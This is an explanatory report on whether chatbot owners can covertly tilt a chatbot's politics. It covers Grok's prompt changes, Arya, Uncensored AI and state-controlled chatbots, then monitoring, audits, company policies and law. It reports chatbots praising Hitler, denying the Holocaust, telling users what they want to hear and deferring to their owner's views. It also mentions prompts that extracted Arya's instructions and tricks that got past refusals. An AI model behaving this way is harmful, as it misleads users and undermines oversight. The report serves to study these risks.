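The restraints are weakest on owners who don't need the chatbot to make money. Apart from a few very rich ones, these owners will mostly control smaller products. A company with a billion users could sell far more influence, but it would also risk losing far more income, staff and public trust. The main exception is a government, which can force the largest company in the country to cooperate, keep out that company's rivals and threaten anyone who leaks.

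## Has anything like this already happened?

No known case fully matches the companion-app story. The closest is Grok, the general assistant that Musk's company xAI built into his social network X. During 2025, xAI repeatedly changed Grok's political answers, sometimes within a day of a complaint from Musk. Smaller companies have designed chatbots from the start to promote a cause, and popular chatbots in China and Russia avoid topics or repeat claims to suit the government.

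### Four episodes in six months

In February 2025, X users noticed a new line in Grok's public system prompt that told the chatbot to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". According to Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an xAI employee who had come from OpenAI. He said that the employee had added the line without asking anyone, that Musk was not involved, and that xAI removed the line as soon as people pointed it out. Two months later, Grok was giving much the answer that the line would have produced. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) reports that by 13 April Grok no longer named the two men as the biggest spreaders of misinformation on X, and replied that it was hard to say who was.

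In the early hours of 14 May, somebody changed Grok's prompt again. For several hours, Grok answered questions on unrelated subjects with claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. This is the episode that Kokotajlo called a clumsy failure. xAI said an unauthorised change had directed Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic" (IT-Online), but didn't name the person responsible. It promised to publish every later version of the prompt, stop employees from changing it without a review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock (Engadget, *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*). Around the same time, Grok expressed doubt that the Nazis had killed six million Jews, because "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives" (The Intercept, 2025).

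The July episode began over the weekend of the 5th and 6th, when xAI openly changed Grok's instructions. The new instructions told Grok not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if it could support them, and to assume that subjective views in the media were biased. By Tuesday, Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler". When a user asked which historical figure would be best suited to deal with Jewish people, it named Adolf Hitler. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* reports that xAI removed the first instruction the same day, and that Grok stopped posting text.

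Outsiders blamed the new instruction, but xAI blamed a software update. In an apology quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), it said the update had brought outdated code into use for 16 hours, which made Grok susceptible to X users' posts, including extremist ones. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, xAI also said that an "unintended action" had given Grok further instructions, such as not to fear offending "people who are politically correct". In both explanations, the problem came from text the software gave the model, and xAI said the underlying model was not at fault. If xAI is right, the prompts it had been publishing since May may not have included every instruction Grok received.

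In the fourth episode, days after the antisemitic posts, users of the new Grok 4 found that it looked up Musk's opinions before answering some political questions, without any known instruction to do so. When the programmer Simon Willison asked it for a one-word answer on whether it supported Israel or Palestine, its log showed that it had searched X for Musk's posts on the subject. The system prompt didn't mention Musk's opinions. Willison thought the model had inferred that it was Musk's product and used his views as a guide when asked for its own.

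xAI largely agreed with him. It said that when someone asked Grok what it thought, the model inferred that it should align with the company or with Musk. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) quotes the new instruction, which told Grok to rely on "independent analysis", and a note from xAI that it was also working on the model itself. The behaviour was patchy. Reporters from the news agency AFP, whose story SpaceDaily carried, found that Grok didn't cite Musk in most cases. But when they asked about New York's mayoral election, it noted that one candidate's plan for a higher minimum wage might conflict with "Elon's vision". An owner could steer a chatbot like this simply by posting his opinions, and nobody inspecting the system prompt would find anything.

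### What the New York Times measured

These episodes attracted attention because the replies were so strange. In September 2025, the New York Times published a test for subtler changes. Its reporters used xAI's developer interface to ask Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago. They repeated the test with each system prompt xAI had used over the previous months, which largely recreated the earlier versions of the chatbot.

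The table combines accounts of the test from The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"* and Digital Watch's *Musk’s influence puts Grok at the centre of AI bias debate*.

| Date in 2025 | Change to the prompt | Answers in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May | Starting point | Declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 |
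| 6 July | Permission to be "politically incorrect" | Said that data linked the left with more violent incidents |
| 8 July | Permission withdrawn | Swung to the left; said that the number of genders was "potentially infinite" |
| 11 July | Told to be more independent and to trust mainstream media less | Swung back to the right; said that there were two genders |
| 15 July and after | Earlier prompt, with the permission, restored | Moved part of the way back towards neutral |

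By 11 July, Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, mostly those about government and the economy. FlowingData notes that they had moved to the left on about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination.

The test shows that an owner can change a chatbot's politics in days, at almost no cost. A single answer can change even faster. In July 2025, a user asked Grok what the biggest threat to Western civilisation was, and it answered misinformation and disinformation. Musk apologised for the answer and promised to fix it by the morning. The next day, Grok's answer was low birth rates, a favourite concern of Musk's.

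Control over Grok's answers as a whole was much cruder. If xAI wanted all of them to move to the political right, about one in three moved left instead. This may be because the prompts named no party and took no position on abortion. They told Grok to be blunt and to distrust the media, and its training determined how it answered. The result was a conservative answer on some questions and, on X in July, praise for Hitler. An owner can get more uniform answers by writing out a position on every issue, but the list would be very embarrassing if it leaked.

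The reporters also tested a version of Grok that xAI sold to businesses without these instructions. Its answers were much more neutral, like those of ChatGPT or Gemini. So the slant in mid-2025 came mainly from the system prompt, although Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* attributes it to fine-tuning. xAI had shown that an owner can rewrite a chatbot's instructions, but not that an owner can retrain a chatbot as in the companion-app story.

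How far right Grok had moved also depends on the questionnaire. Researchers at the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, tested it in late 2025 and found that it had shifted clearly to the right on one popular political quiz since an earlier test. But on another quiz, from the Pew Research Center, it was classified as an "establishment liberal".

### Grok in 2026

More recent measurements suggest that Grok now leans right, though they differ on how and when. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) had scripted users reveal their politics in conversation, ask whether abortion should be legal, and press twice for a direct answer. One set of these conversations used Grok 3 in February 2026 and another used Grok 4.3 in July, so the two releases can be compared. AI judges scored the answers from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

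Grok 3 and Grok 4.3 both usually declined to take a side. When Grok 3 did answer, it agreed with whoever was asking, averaging 9.2 with strongly liberal users and 1.9 with moderately conservative ones. Grok 4.3 still agreed with conservatives, averaging 0.83 with the strongest of them, but its answers to liberals fell to between 3.9 and 4.7. It also answered conservatives more often. If refusals count as a neutral 5, the overall average fell only from 5.10 to 4.72, so a test that compared only overall averages would have missed the change.

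Grok 3 behaved like a chatbot trained on users' approval, but Grok 4.3 agreed with only one side. That is closer to what an owner with political aims would want, though Timoneda points out that the change could be a side effect of other training decisions.

On climate change, Grok 4.3 still adjusted its answers to the user's views. It averaged 9.64 out of 10 for agreement with the scientific consensus when the user gave no opinion, but 6.78 with strong sceptics. About a quarter of its answers to sceptics took their side outright, saying that warming was mostly natural and the threat exaggerated. Four of the five other systems in the study, including GPT and Claude, gave sceptics and believers nearly identical answers. Grok's behaviour of July 2025 did not recur in the conversations about Nazism, which it condemned every time, even when the user sympathised with it.

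Before the November 2026 midterm elections, Convovo, a design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 races, telling them to give one name without hedging. Grok recommended the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT recommended the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic districts.

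Few users would have seen these recommendations, because Convovo used the developer interface and the consumer apps refused the same question. Сизов (2026) reports in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* that Parikh later got the apps to answer with simple tricks, and their choices largely matched the earlier ones. The results also show why a strong lean is poor evidence of an owner's intentions. GPT's answers were even more one-sided than Grok's, although OpenAI says it designs ChatGPT to be objective.

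Grok's choices seem to have depended on what it found online. It consulted a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of its answers and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. Without web access, it refused to choose in 27 of 30 cases, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026). This doesn't prove that the conservative sources caused the Republican picks, since Grok may have searched for sources that matched a lean it already had. The researchers also found signs that some of Grok's requests contained extra instructions, but couldn't read those instructions.

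Grok's model also writes Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that xAI launched in October 2025 as a less biased alternative to Wikipedia. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, used a text classifier to estimate whether each sentence's writer supported conservatives or liberals in politicians' biographies. In February 2026, 89% of 572 Republican biographies read as more conservative on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia. Among 590 Democrats, the split was almost even. Grokipedia's biography of Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, calls him "a longstanding pro-life advocate", while Wikipedia says only that he signed an abortion law.

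Koch and Posztos found that the more conservative a politician's voting record, the further right the biography moved, and that the most liberal politicians' biographies moved left. Grokipedia therefore seems to describe politicians somewhat as their own supporters would, rather than simply favouring Republicans. Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent at least $100,000 received no detectable extra help, though there were only 27 of them. The classifier can't always distinguish taking a politician's side from describing the politician's position, so part of the effect may not be bias. Other AI systems had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times by March 2026, so any slant in it can reach people who have never used Grok.

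### Chatbots built for a cause

Gab, the fringe social network behind the chatbot Arya, wrote out a position on every issue. Gilbert's *Gab's Racist AI Chatbots Have Been Instructed to Deny the Holocaust*, published in the magazine WIRED in February 2024, reported that Arya revealed its instructions when given suitable prompts. The instructions were to believe that "the Holocaust narrative is exaggerated", that climate change is a scam and that the 2020 American election was rigged, and to oppose vaccines. Gab's founder, Andrew Torba, didn't deny any of this and advertised the chatbots as uncensored.

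Arya's instructions worked, but the chatbot performed poorly. In the Brookings test, it was the most conservative of seven chatbots on both quizzes. However, its answers to 42.5% of the questions varied when the researchers repeated them, and it sometimes scrambled words, writing "agreeStrongly" for "strongly agree".

Arya's audience is uncertain. Torba claimed to be gaining 100,000 users a week. When WIRED asked for evidence, he replied that he was the chief executive and had told them the number. Better figures exist for Arya's account on X, which began answering users who tagged it on 12 July 2025, four days after Grok's antisemitic posts. According to Blue Square Alliance Against Hate's *Gab AI*, the account posted more than 56,000 replies within a few weeks, and they received over 9 million views. This averages about 160 views per reply, though one person can account for many views.

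Arya plainly reached far fewer people than Grok. X users had tagged Grok in over 44 million posts since March of that year, compared with 92,000 for Arya. The same organisation puts the views of posts mentioning Grok at 45 trillion, more than 5,000 for every person on Earth, so its view counts may be unreliable.

Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, has a chatbot called Truth Search that runs on technology from Perplexity. It cited a handful of conservative outlets in every answer, often articles that had little to do with the question. Its answers still placed it on the left in both Brookings quizzes, so choosing the sources a chatbot displays does not necessarily change the political leaning of its responses.

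A chatbot with few users can still reach a large audience if people share what it writes. Uncensored AI, which two entrepreneurs founded in Nebraska in 2023, advertises unfiltered answers on controversial subjects. NewsGuard found that it made false claims about the 2020 election, blamed Israeli agents for the killing of Charlie Kirk, and suggested that Trump had staged attempts on his own life. American influencers with a combined 3.4 million followers on X posted screenshots of such answers as if they were evidence. That total counts people more than once if they follow several of the influencers, and the chatbot's own user numbers are not public.

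*Uncensored AI* (Thomas and Schumann, 2026) describes how Euronews's fact-checkers ran their own tests of the chatbot. It denied the Holocaust, called immigration to Europe "engineered population transfer" and said the European Union rigs elections. Sometimes the same question produced a thoughtful answer instead. The company didn't respond to questions, so it isn't clear whether it meant to promote these theories or just removed the model's safeguards. The influencers benefited either way, because they could pick the answers they wanted.

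### Chatbots under state control

In the summer of 2017, before large language models existed, the Chinese technology company Tencent withdrew two chatbots from its messaging service QQ. BabyQ had answered "no" when a user asked whether it loved the Communist Party, and Microsoft's XiaoBing had told users that its dream was to go to America. When Reuters reporters later tried BabyQ on its developer's website, it answered a question about the party by suggesting a change of subject. It is unclear whether officials ordered the changes or the companies made them to avoid trouble.

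The government has since put its requirements in writing, in interim measures on generative AI that took effect on 15 August 2023. The measures require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that encourages people to overthrow the socialist system or that damages the country's image. A company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm.

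A technical standard from 2024 explains how to test for this. The company needs at least 500 questions that the chatbot should refuse and another 500 that it should answer, some of them about China's political system, history and national heroes. The chatbot must refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second, so a company can't meet the standard by having its chatbot avoid politics altogether.

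These rules let the state control what a chatbot may say to a very large audience, but they don't require the chatbot to persuade anyone. A chatbot that declines to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre withholds information from its users without necessarily changing what they already believe. This may still matter a great deal to young people who have never heard of the massacre.

Euronews tested Alice, Russia's most prominent chatbot, made by the technology company Yandex, with questions about the war in Ukraine (Nilsson-Julien, 2026, *Russia's war in Ukraine*). In English, Alice refused to answer. In Ukrainian, it mostly refused or repeated the Kremlin's line, and in Russian it mainly made false claims that matched that line. But refusals aren't always a sign that a chatbot's own government has influenced it. In a study that Timoneda cites, Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions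 about Vladimir Putin in Russian but only 19% in English.

### The cases and the six conditions

The table shows which of the six conditions for serious harm each case meets. Most of the controllers changed instructions rather than retraining a model, so the third condition here covers any change to a chatbot's answers that leaves the chatbot fit to use.

| Case | Large audience | Willing controller | Change works | Users stay | Beliefs change and last | No timely halt |
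|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, February 2025 | Yes | One employee, says xAI | Yes, briefly | Apparently | Not measured | No |
| Grok, May 2025 | Yes | An unnamed person | No | Apparently | Not measured | No |
| Grok, antisemitic posts | Yes | No, says xAI | No | Apparently | Not measured | No |
| Grok 4 and Musk's views | Yes | No, says xAI | Partly | Apparently | Not measured | No |
| Grok's wider shift, 2025–26 | Yes | Probably | Partly | Apparently | Not measured | Yes |
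| Arya | Unproven | Yes | Partly | Unknown | Not measured | Yes |
| Uncensored AI | Unknown | Unclear | Mostly | Unknown | Not measured | Yes |
| Chinese chatbots and Alice | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Probably | Not measured | Yes |

Grok's wider shift most closely resembles the companion-app story. Musk publicly complained about Grok's answers and promised to change them, and they then changed, though unevenly. Journalists noticed, but nobody outside xAI could make the company stop. The sudden episodes ended quickly because Grok was posting bizarre replies publicly, whereas a companion app's replies would be private.

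The evidence behind the entries for Grok's users is weak. Grok still had a large audience in 2026, so its politics had not driven everyone away, but we can't tell from user totals how many people left in disgust or joined because they liked the new answers. X also puts Grok in front of people who never chose to use it.

Nobody measured whether any of these chatbots changed its users' beliefs. The New York Times, Timoneda and Convovo all tested only what Grok wrote.

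## Would anyone notice, and could it be stopped?

Outsiders caught Grok's worst answers within days, but those were public and absurd. A companion chatbot talks to one person at a time. A user might send a newspaper a screenshot of the chatbot praising Hitler. They would probably not notice if it explained one party's housing policy in three sentences and the other party's in one, and they couldn't see how it had answered anyone else.

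Long conversations make concealment easier. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) point out that persuasion can proceed in steps too small to notice, and that people talk to AI far too much for humans to review it all. They suggest using software to detect manipulation. But only the operator has all the conversations, so in the companion-app story the owner would be checking itself. Fact-checkers wouldn't help much either if the chatbot misleads people with true statements.

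### Watching from outside

Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, describe further obstacles. A chatbot's answers vary at random, and a company can change the model, the system prompt or the surrounding software without announcing it. Many answers vanish when the user closes the page. If nobody asked a chatbot a particular question last month, nobody can find out now how it would have answered then. Metaxa and Engler therefore want researchers to ask chatbots the same questions every day or week and keep the answers.

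Before the 2024 American election, MIT researchers put more than 12,000 prompts to 12 models almost daily from July to November and collected over 16 million responses, according to MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI*. In September 2025, while Texas legislators were debating a bill to restrict abortion pills, Metaxa and Engler's weekly project, AI Watchman, recorded a rise in GPT-5's refusals to answer questions about abortion. The rate was back to normal a week later, and Metaxa and Engler can't tell whether OpenAI intended the change.

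So monitoring can catch a brief change that few users would have noticed. But refusals are easy to count, and OpenAI's models are among the most closely watched. Someone would have to start monitoring the companion app before its sale to have earlier answers to compare with the new ones.

Standard questions would also miss a chatbot that brings up politics by itself. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, basic income came up in about two of at least 80 conversations per person. At a rate of one in 40, a tester would need 119 ordinary conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing one such remark:

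1 − (39/40)¹¹⁹ ≈ 0.95

Software could hold that many conversations in an afternoon. It would be much harder to show that the remark came from a deliberate policy, because the old version might have said something similar now and then.

### Inside 160 ChatGPT accounts

Most tests of political slant use the developer interface, which lets software send questions straight to a model. The consumer product has its own system prompt and search tools, and often a memory of earlier conversations, so the Algorithms+Elections Project ran its Princeton audit, described earlier, inside people's own accounts. The 160 participants lived in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all of which had competitive Senate races in November 2026.

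Each participant installed a browser extension that sent ChatGPT questions about the candidates, the administration, local election news and how to vote. It asked every question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. ChatGPT's answers to the same question can vary, so the researchers needed the repeats to isolate the effect of memory. AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI then rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans), with no indication of which answers had used memory.

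With memory on, answers moved towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations, enough to move a mid-range answer past about 4% of the others. Some answers changed far more. When a Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy asked how to vote, the answer scored 0 without memory, but with memory it scored −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. The audit found only two outright endorsements, both with memory on.

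The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised. The researchers found no substantial difference in tone or in the sources cited, so simply counting conservative and liberal sources would have missed it. A test through the developer interface would also have missed it, because the model would have had no history with the user to draw on.

These results are preliminary, and the researchers say the numbers may change. The true effect of personalisation could also be larger than the measured one, because ChatGPT's models can often still access a user's full name and rough location when memory is off.

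Encouragingly, the audit detected a very small lean with only 160 people, because it compared the answers each person got with memory on and off. But this method only detects a lean that depends on the user. If an owner tilted every answer towards the same party, the tilt would appear in both sets of answers and cancel out in the comparison. To find it, researchers would need answers from before the change or an agreed standard for a neutral answer. They would also need volunteers, and people may be less willing to give researchers access to a companion app than to an assistant they use for work.

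### How many people would it take to see opinions move?

Detecting a change in users is much harder than detecting one in answers. Suppose researchers could randomly give some people the slanted chatbot and others the old one, and then ask everyone a political question once. The number of people needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d²

where σ is the standard deviation of people's answers and d is the difference the researchers want to find. This is the earlier rule for comparing two versions of a chatbot, with its factor of 16 written out: 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference at 80%. If answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 30, a one-point difference requires about 14,100 people per group. Half a point requires about 56,400, because halving the difference quadruples the number.

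Averages over all users will often be that small. In the cautious calculation for a chatbot with 20 million users, 15% of them heard its political case. If it moved only those users, by 3 points, the average over all users would be 0.45 points.

Asking people before and after the retraining would reduce the scatter to about 15 points, as in the British experiments, and the trial would need only a quarter as many people. But outsiders would have to ask the first question before the retraining, and they would rarely know it was coming.

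Researchers can rarely assign people at random to different versions of a chatbot, because only the operator decides who gets which version. Gauthier and colleagues could do it on X because the network let users choose between two feeds. A retrained companion app would not let users switch back to the old version. Researchers could pay some users to stop using the app, but this would measure the effect of having a companion at all, not the effect of retraining it. Comparing users with non-users is weaker still, since people who choose a companion app may differ in their politics from people who don't.

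The company has none of these problems, so an owner could find out whether the slant was working far more easily than a regulator could. Chai put at least 10,000 users in each of its test groups, and an app with three million users could form groups of 56,400 without anyone noticing.

### Looking inside the company

Some companies let outsiders see part of what controls a chatbot. xAI publishes Grok's system prompts, for example, but Metaxa and Engler say the industry discloses prompt changes inconsistently. Outsiders also can't tell from a published prompt whether a model has been retrained.

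Developers also test their own models for political bias. Anthropic, for example, has published software that scores a model's "political even-handedness". Such tests can catch unintended drift, but a company that wants a slant can skip them or choose a definition of neutrality that its chatbot meets. Neutrality is hard to define even for honest companies. Metaxa and Engler cite research in which training models to be truthful made them lean left, so an owner could present a new slant as correcting an old one.

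Researchers have also practised finding hidden behaviour in models. *AuditBench* (2026) is a collection of 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties and opposition to AI regulation. An AI agent questions each model and tries to identify its hidden behaviour. The agent did best with tools that need no access to the model's parameters, which is encouraging for outsiders who lack that access. But the tools' effectiveness varied greatly depending on how the models had been trained.

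*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) also used *AuditBench* models, to test a newer method that brings out hidden behaviour by training a limited number of a model's parameters a little further. It reports that the method worked on all seven models tried. The researchers had screened 13 models and kept only those that showed the behaviour in more than half of their replies to prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. This was a sensible way to get a clean test, but it excluded six models whose behaviour was faint or unreliable, and a chatbot with a very slight tilt would resemble those six more than the seven tested.

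The method needs the model's parameters, so an outside investigator would need the company's cooperation. A few companies have begun to give outside evaluators access. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced employee-like access for METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as its first assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that the pilot falls short of the promise.

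Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* shows what such a visit could uncover. From early December, Transluce's staff have six weeks to review selected internal tests for deception and manipulation, with privileged access to a few models. They take no money from OpenAI and can say publicly which access requests OpenAI refused. OpenAI approves the staff, can request redactions of non-public information, and bars them from publishing results on models it hasn't released. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full report.

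An evaluator with this access might well come across a training run that rewarded a chatbot for praising a political party. But Transluce's job is to judge how well OpenAI's tests catch a model's misbehaviour, not to look for misbehaviour by OpenAI's leaders. Someone could also rewrite the system prompt the day after the visit ended.

### What the companies have promised

In 2023, OpenAI listed persuasion among four dangers it would track in its models, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models acting on their own. It dropped persuasion from the list in April 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company already forbids using its products to manipulate political views and investigates misuse, and that many of the problems "require solutions at a systemic or societal level".

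OpenAI also said that persuasion doesn't meet its criteria for a tracked danger. A danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. These criteria suit biological weapons much better than propaganda. OpenAI didn't say which of them persuasion fails, but a slow change in opinion is hard to measure and not immediate, and a chatbot might swing an election without causing any deaths.

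Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, told Fortune (2025) that the change was a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive. In the same article, an AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI defended it, arguing that persuasion is difficult to test before release and that terms of service could deal with misuse. That defence is reasonable when customers are the danger, but terms of service don't help if the company that writes them is the one campaigning.

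Another change in the same document is more directly relevant to retraining. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained on X that OpenAI no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. Under the new rules, if OpenAI had already judged a model below its danger thresholds, a further-trained version would ordinarily need no extra safety measures unless there was reason to think it had become much more capable. Retraining a model to have a political slant would not meet that exception, because the slant does not make the model more capable.

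OpenAI returned to the subject in May 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published to meet Californian and European rules. The framework lists "harmful manipulation" as a risk and mentions election interference. It sets out three tiers of danger for cyberattacks but none for manipulation, because OpenAI considers its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release will usually work better than testing beforehand. Monitoring suits a danger that depends on how people use a chatbot, but here too OpenAI would be monitoring itself.

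In September 2025, by contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety rules. The current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), applies the threshold to a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, with harm on a severe scale. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must review its safeguards before release. To test for this, Google DeepMind (2026) randomly assigns people to a model told to steer them, a model given no such explicit instruction, or material without AI, and compares how their attitudes and behaviour change.

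This is more than OpenAI does, but the threshold depends on how strongly a model can persuade. A chatbot that moves each user by one point persuades very weakly, but could still do harm if it had a hundred million users. The safeguards also mostly address outsiders. Google DeepMind considers background checks and limits on access sufficient against misuse by insiders, but neither would restrain the people who run the company. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the framework, criticises the company for relying on its own judgement with little outside accountability.

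Outside auditors might supply some of that accountability. In September 2026, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose voluntary commitments include working with external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had agreed to hire auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may be in place before anyone has decided what they should check. Checking for political slant would be awkward under an agreement with the White House, since the government has its own political interests.

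### What the law covers

The European Union's AI Act has banned deliberately manipulative or deceptive AI techniques since February 2025. The ban applies when a technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It covers companies of any size that offer a chatbot in the EU.

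The owner of a chatbot that talked a diabetic out of taking insulin by inventing a plot among doctors would clearly risk prosecution. A slight political tilt would be much harder to prosecute, because a prosecutor would have to show that selectively presented facts impaired a voter's judgement and that voting for another party is a significant harm. The owner's intentions might be easier to prove than the effect, particularly if investigators found training data labelled by how far each reply had moved someone's vote.

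The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Developers of the most powerful models who sign it agree to assess the risk of harmful manipulation. The underlying legal duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the EU presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. California's frontier AI law has a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations and focuses on catastrophes that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

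Some American states regulate companion chatbots specifically. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to tell users, at least where they could be misled, that they are talking to software. California adds protections for children. Neither law covers political content, so a companion could remind its user every three hours that it is an AI and still repeatedly praise a candidate.

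American legislators would struggle to ban political slant in chatbots. The First Amendment protects a newspaper's right to favour a party, and in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court's majority wrote that a state can't alter private companies' speech to advance its own idea of political balance. The case concerned social media feeds, and courts haven't settled how far the same protection extends to chatbots. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the company behind Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

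Apart from the constitutional problem, letting officials decide which chatbots are slanted is risky because they could use that power to force a slant on all of them, and governments are among those with the most to gain from controlling chatbots. A law requiring companies to announce changes to a chatbot's political instructions would carry less of this risk. American courts tend to tolerate disclosure rules more than rules about content, although they have blocked some disclosure rules too. Existing consumer law might also help. If an owner advertised a companion chatbot as impartial while training it to campaign, regulators could pursue the false advertising without ruling on the politics.

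### A small company with an open-weight model

The buyer of the failing companion app would escape most of these rules by running an open-weight model on rented computers.

| Rule or commitment | Would it bind the buyer? | What it would leave uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks | No | Other companies' products |
| White House auditor agreement | No | Everyone except the companies that signed |
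| EU code of practice and California's frontier law | Almost certainly not | Smaller models, and most retraining of large ones |
| EU ban on manipulative techniques | Yes, if the app is offered in the EU | Slant without provable significant harm |
| New York and California companion laws | Yes, for users in those states | Political content |
| Consumer law on false advertising | Yes | An owner who never promised impartiality |

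Even if the buyer chose a very large open-weight model, the duties for systemic risk would mostly stay with the company that built it. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that retrains someone else's model takes on those duties only if it uses more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. Retraining a companion to favour a party would use a tiny fraction of that. The model's licence might forbid political manipulation, but some popular open-weight models have licences that allow almost any use.

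The EU's ban is the strongest of the rules that remain. Its maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, and for small companies the lower of the two applies. A company with a turnover of €2 million would be fined at most €140,000, which a rich owner could treat as a campaign expense. Authorities can also order a company to withdraw a banned system, which would hurt it more than the fine.

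But an authority has to suspect something before it can issue an order, and an investigation can easily take longer than an election campaign. If the owner restored the old model the day after the vote, anyone who then tested the app would find an ordinary companion chatbot. The retrained model and the records of what it had told people would be on the company's computers, and the owner could delete them before an investigator asked for them.
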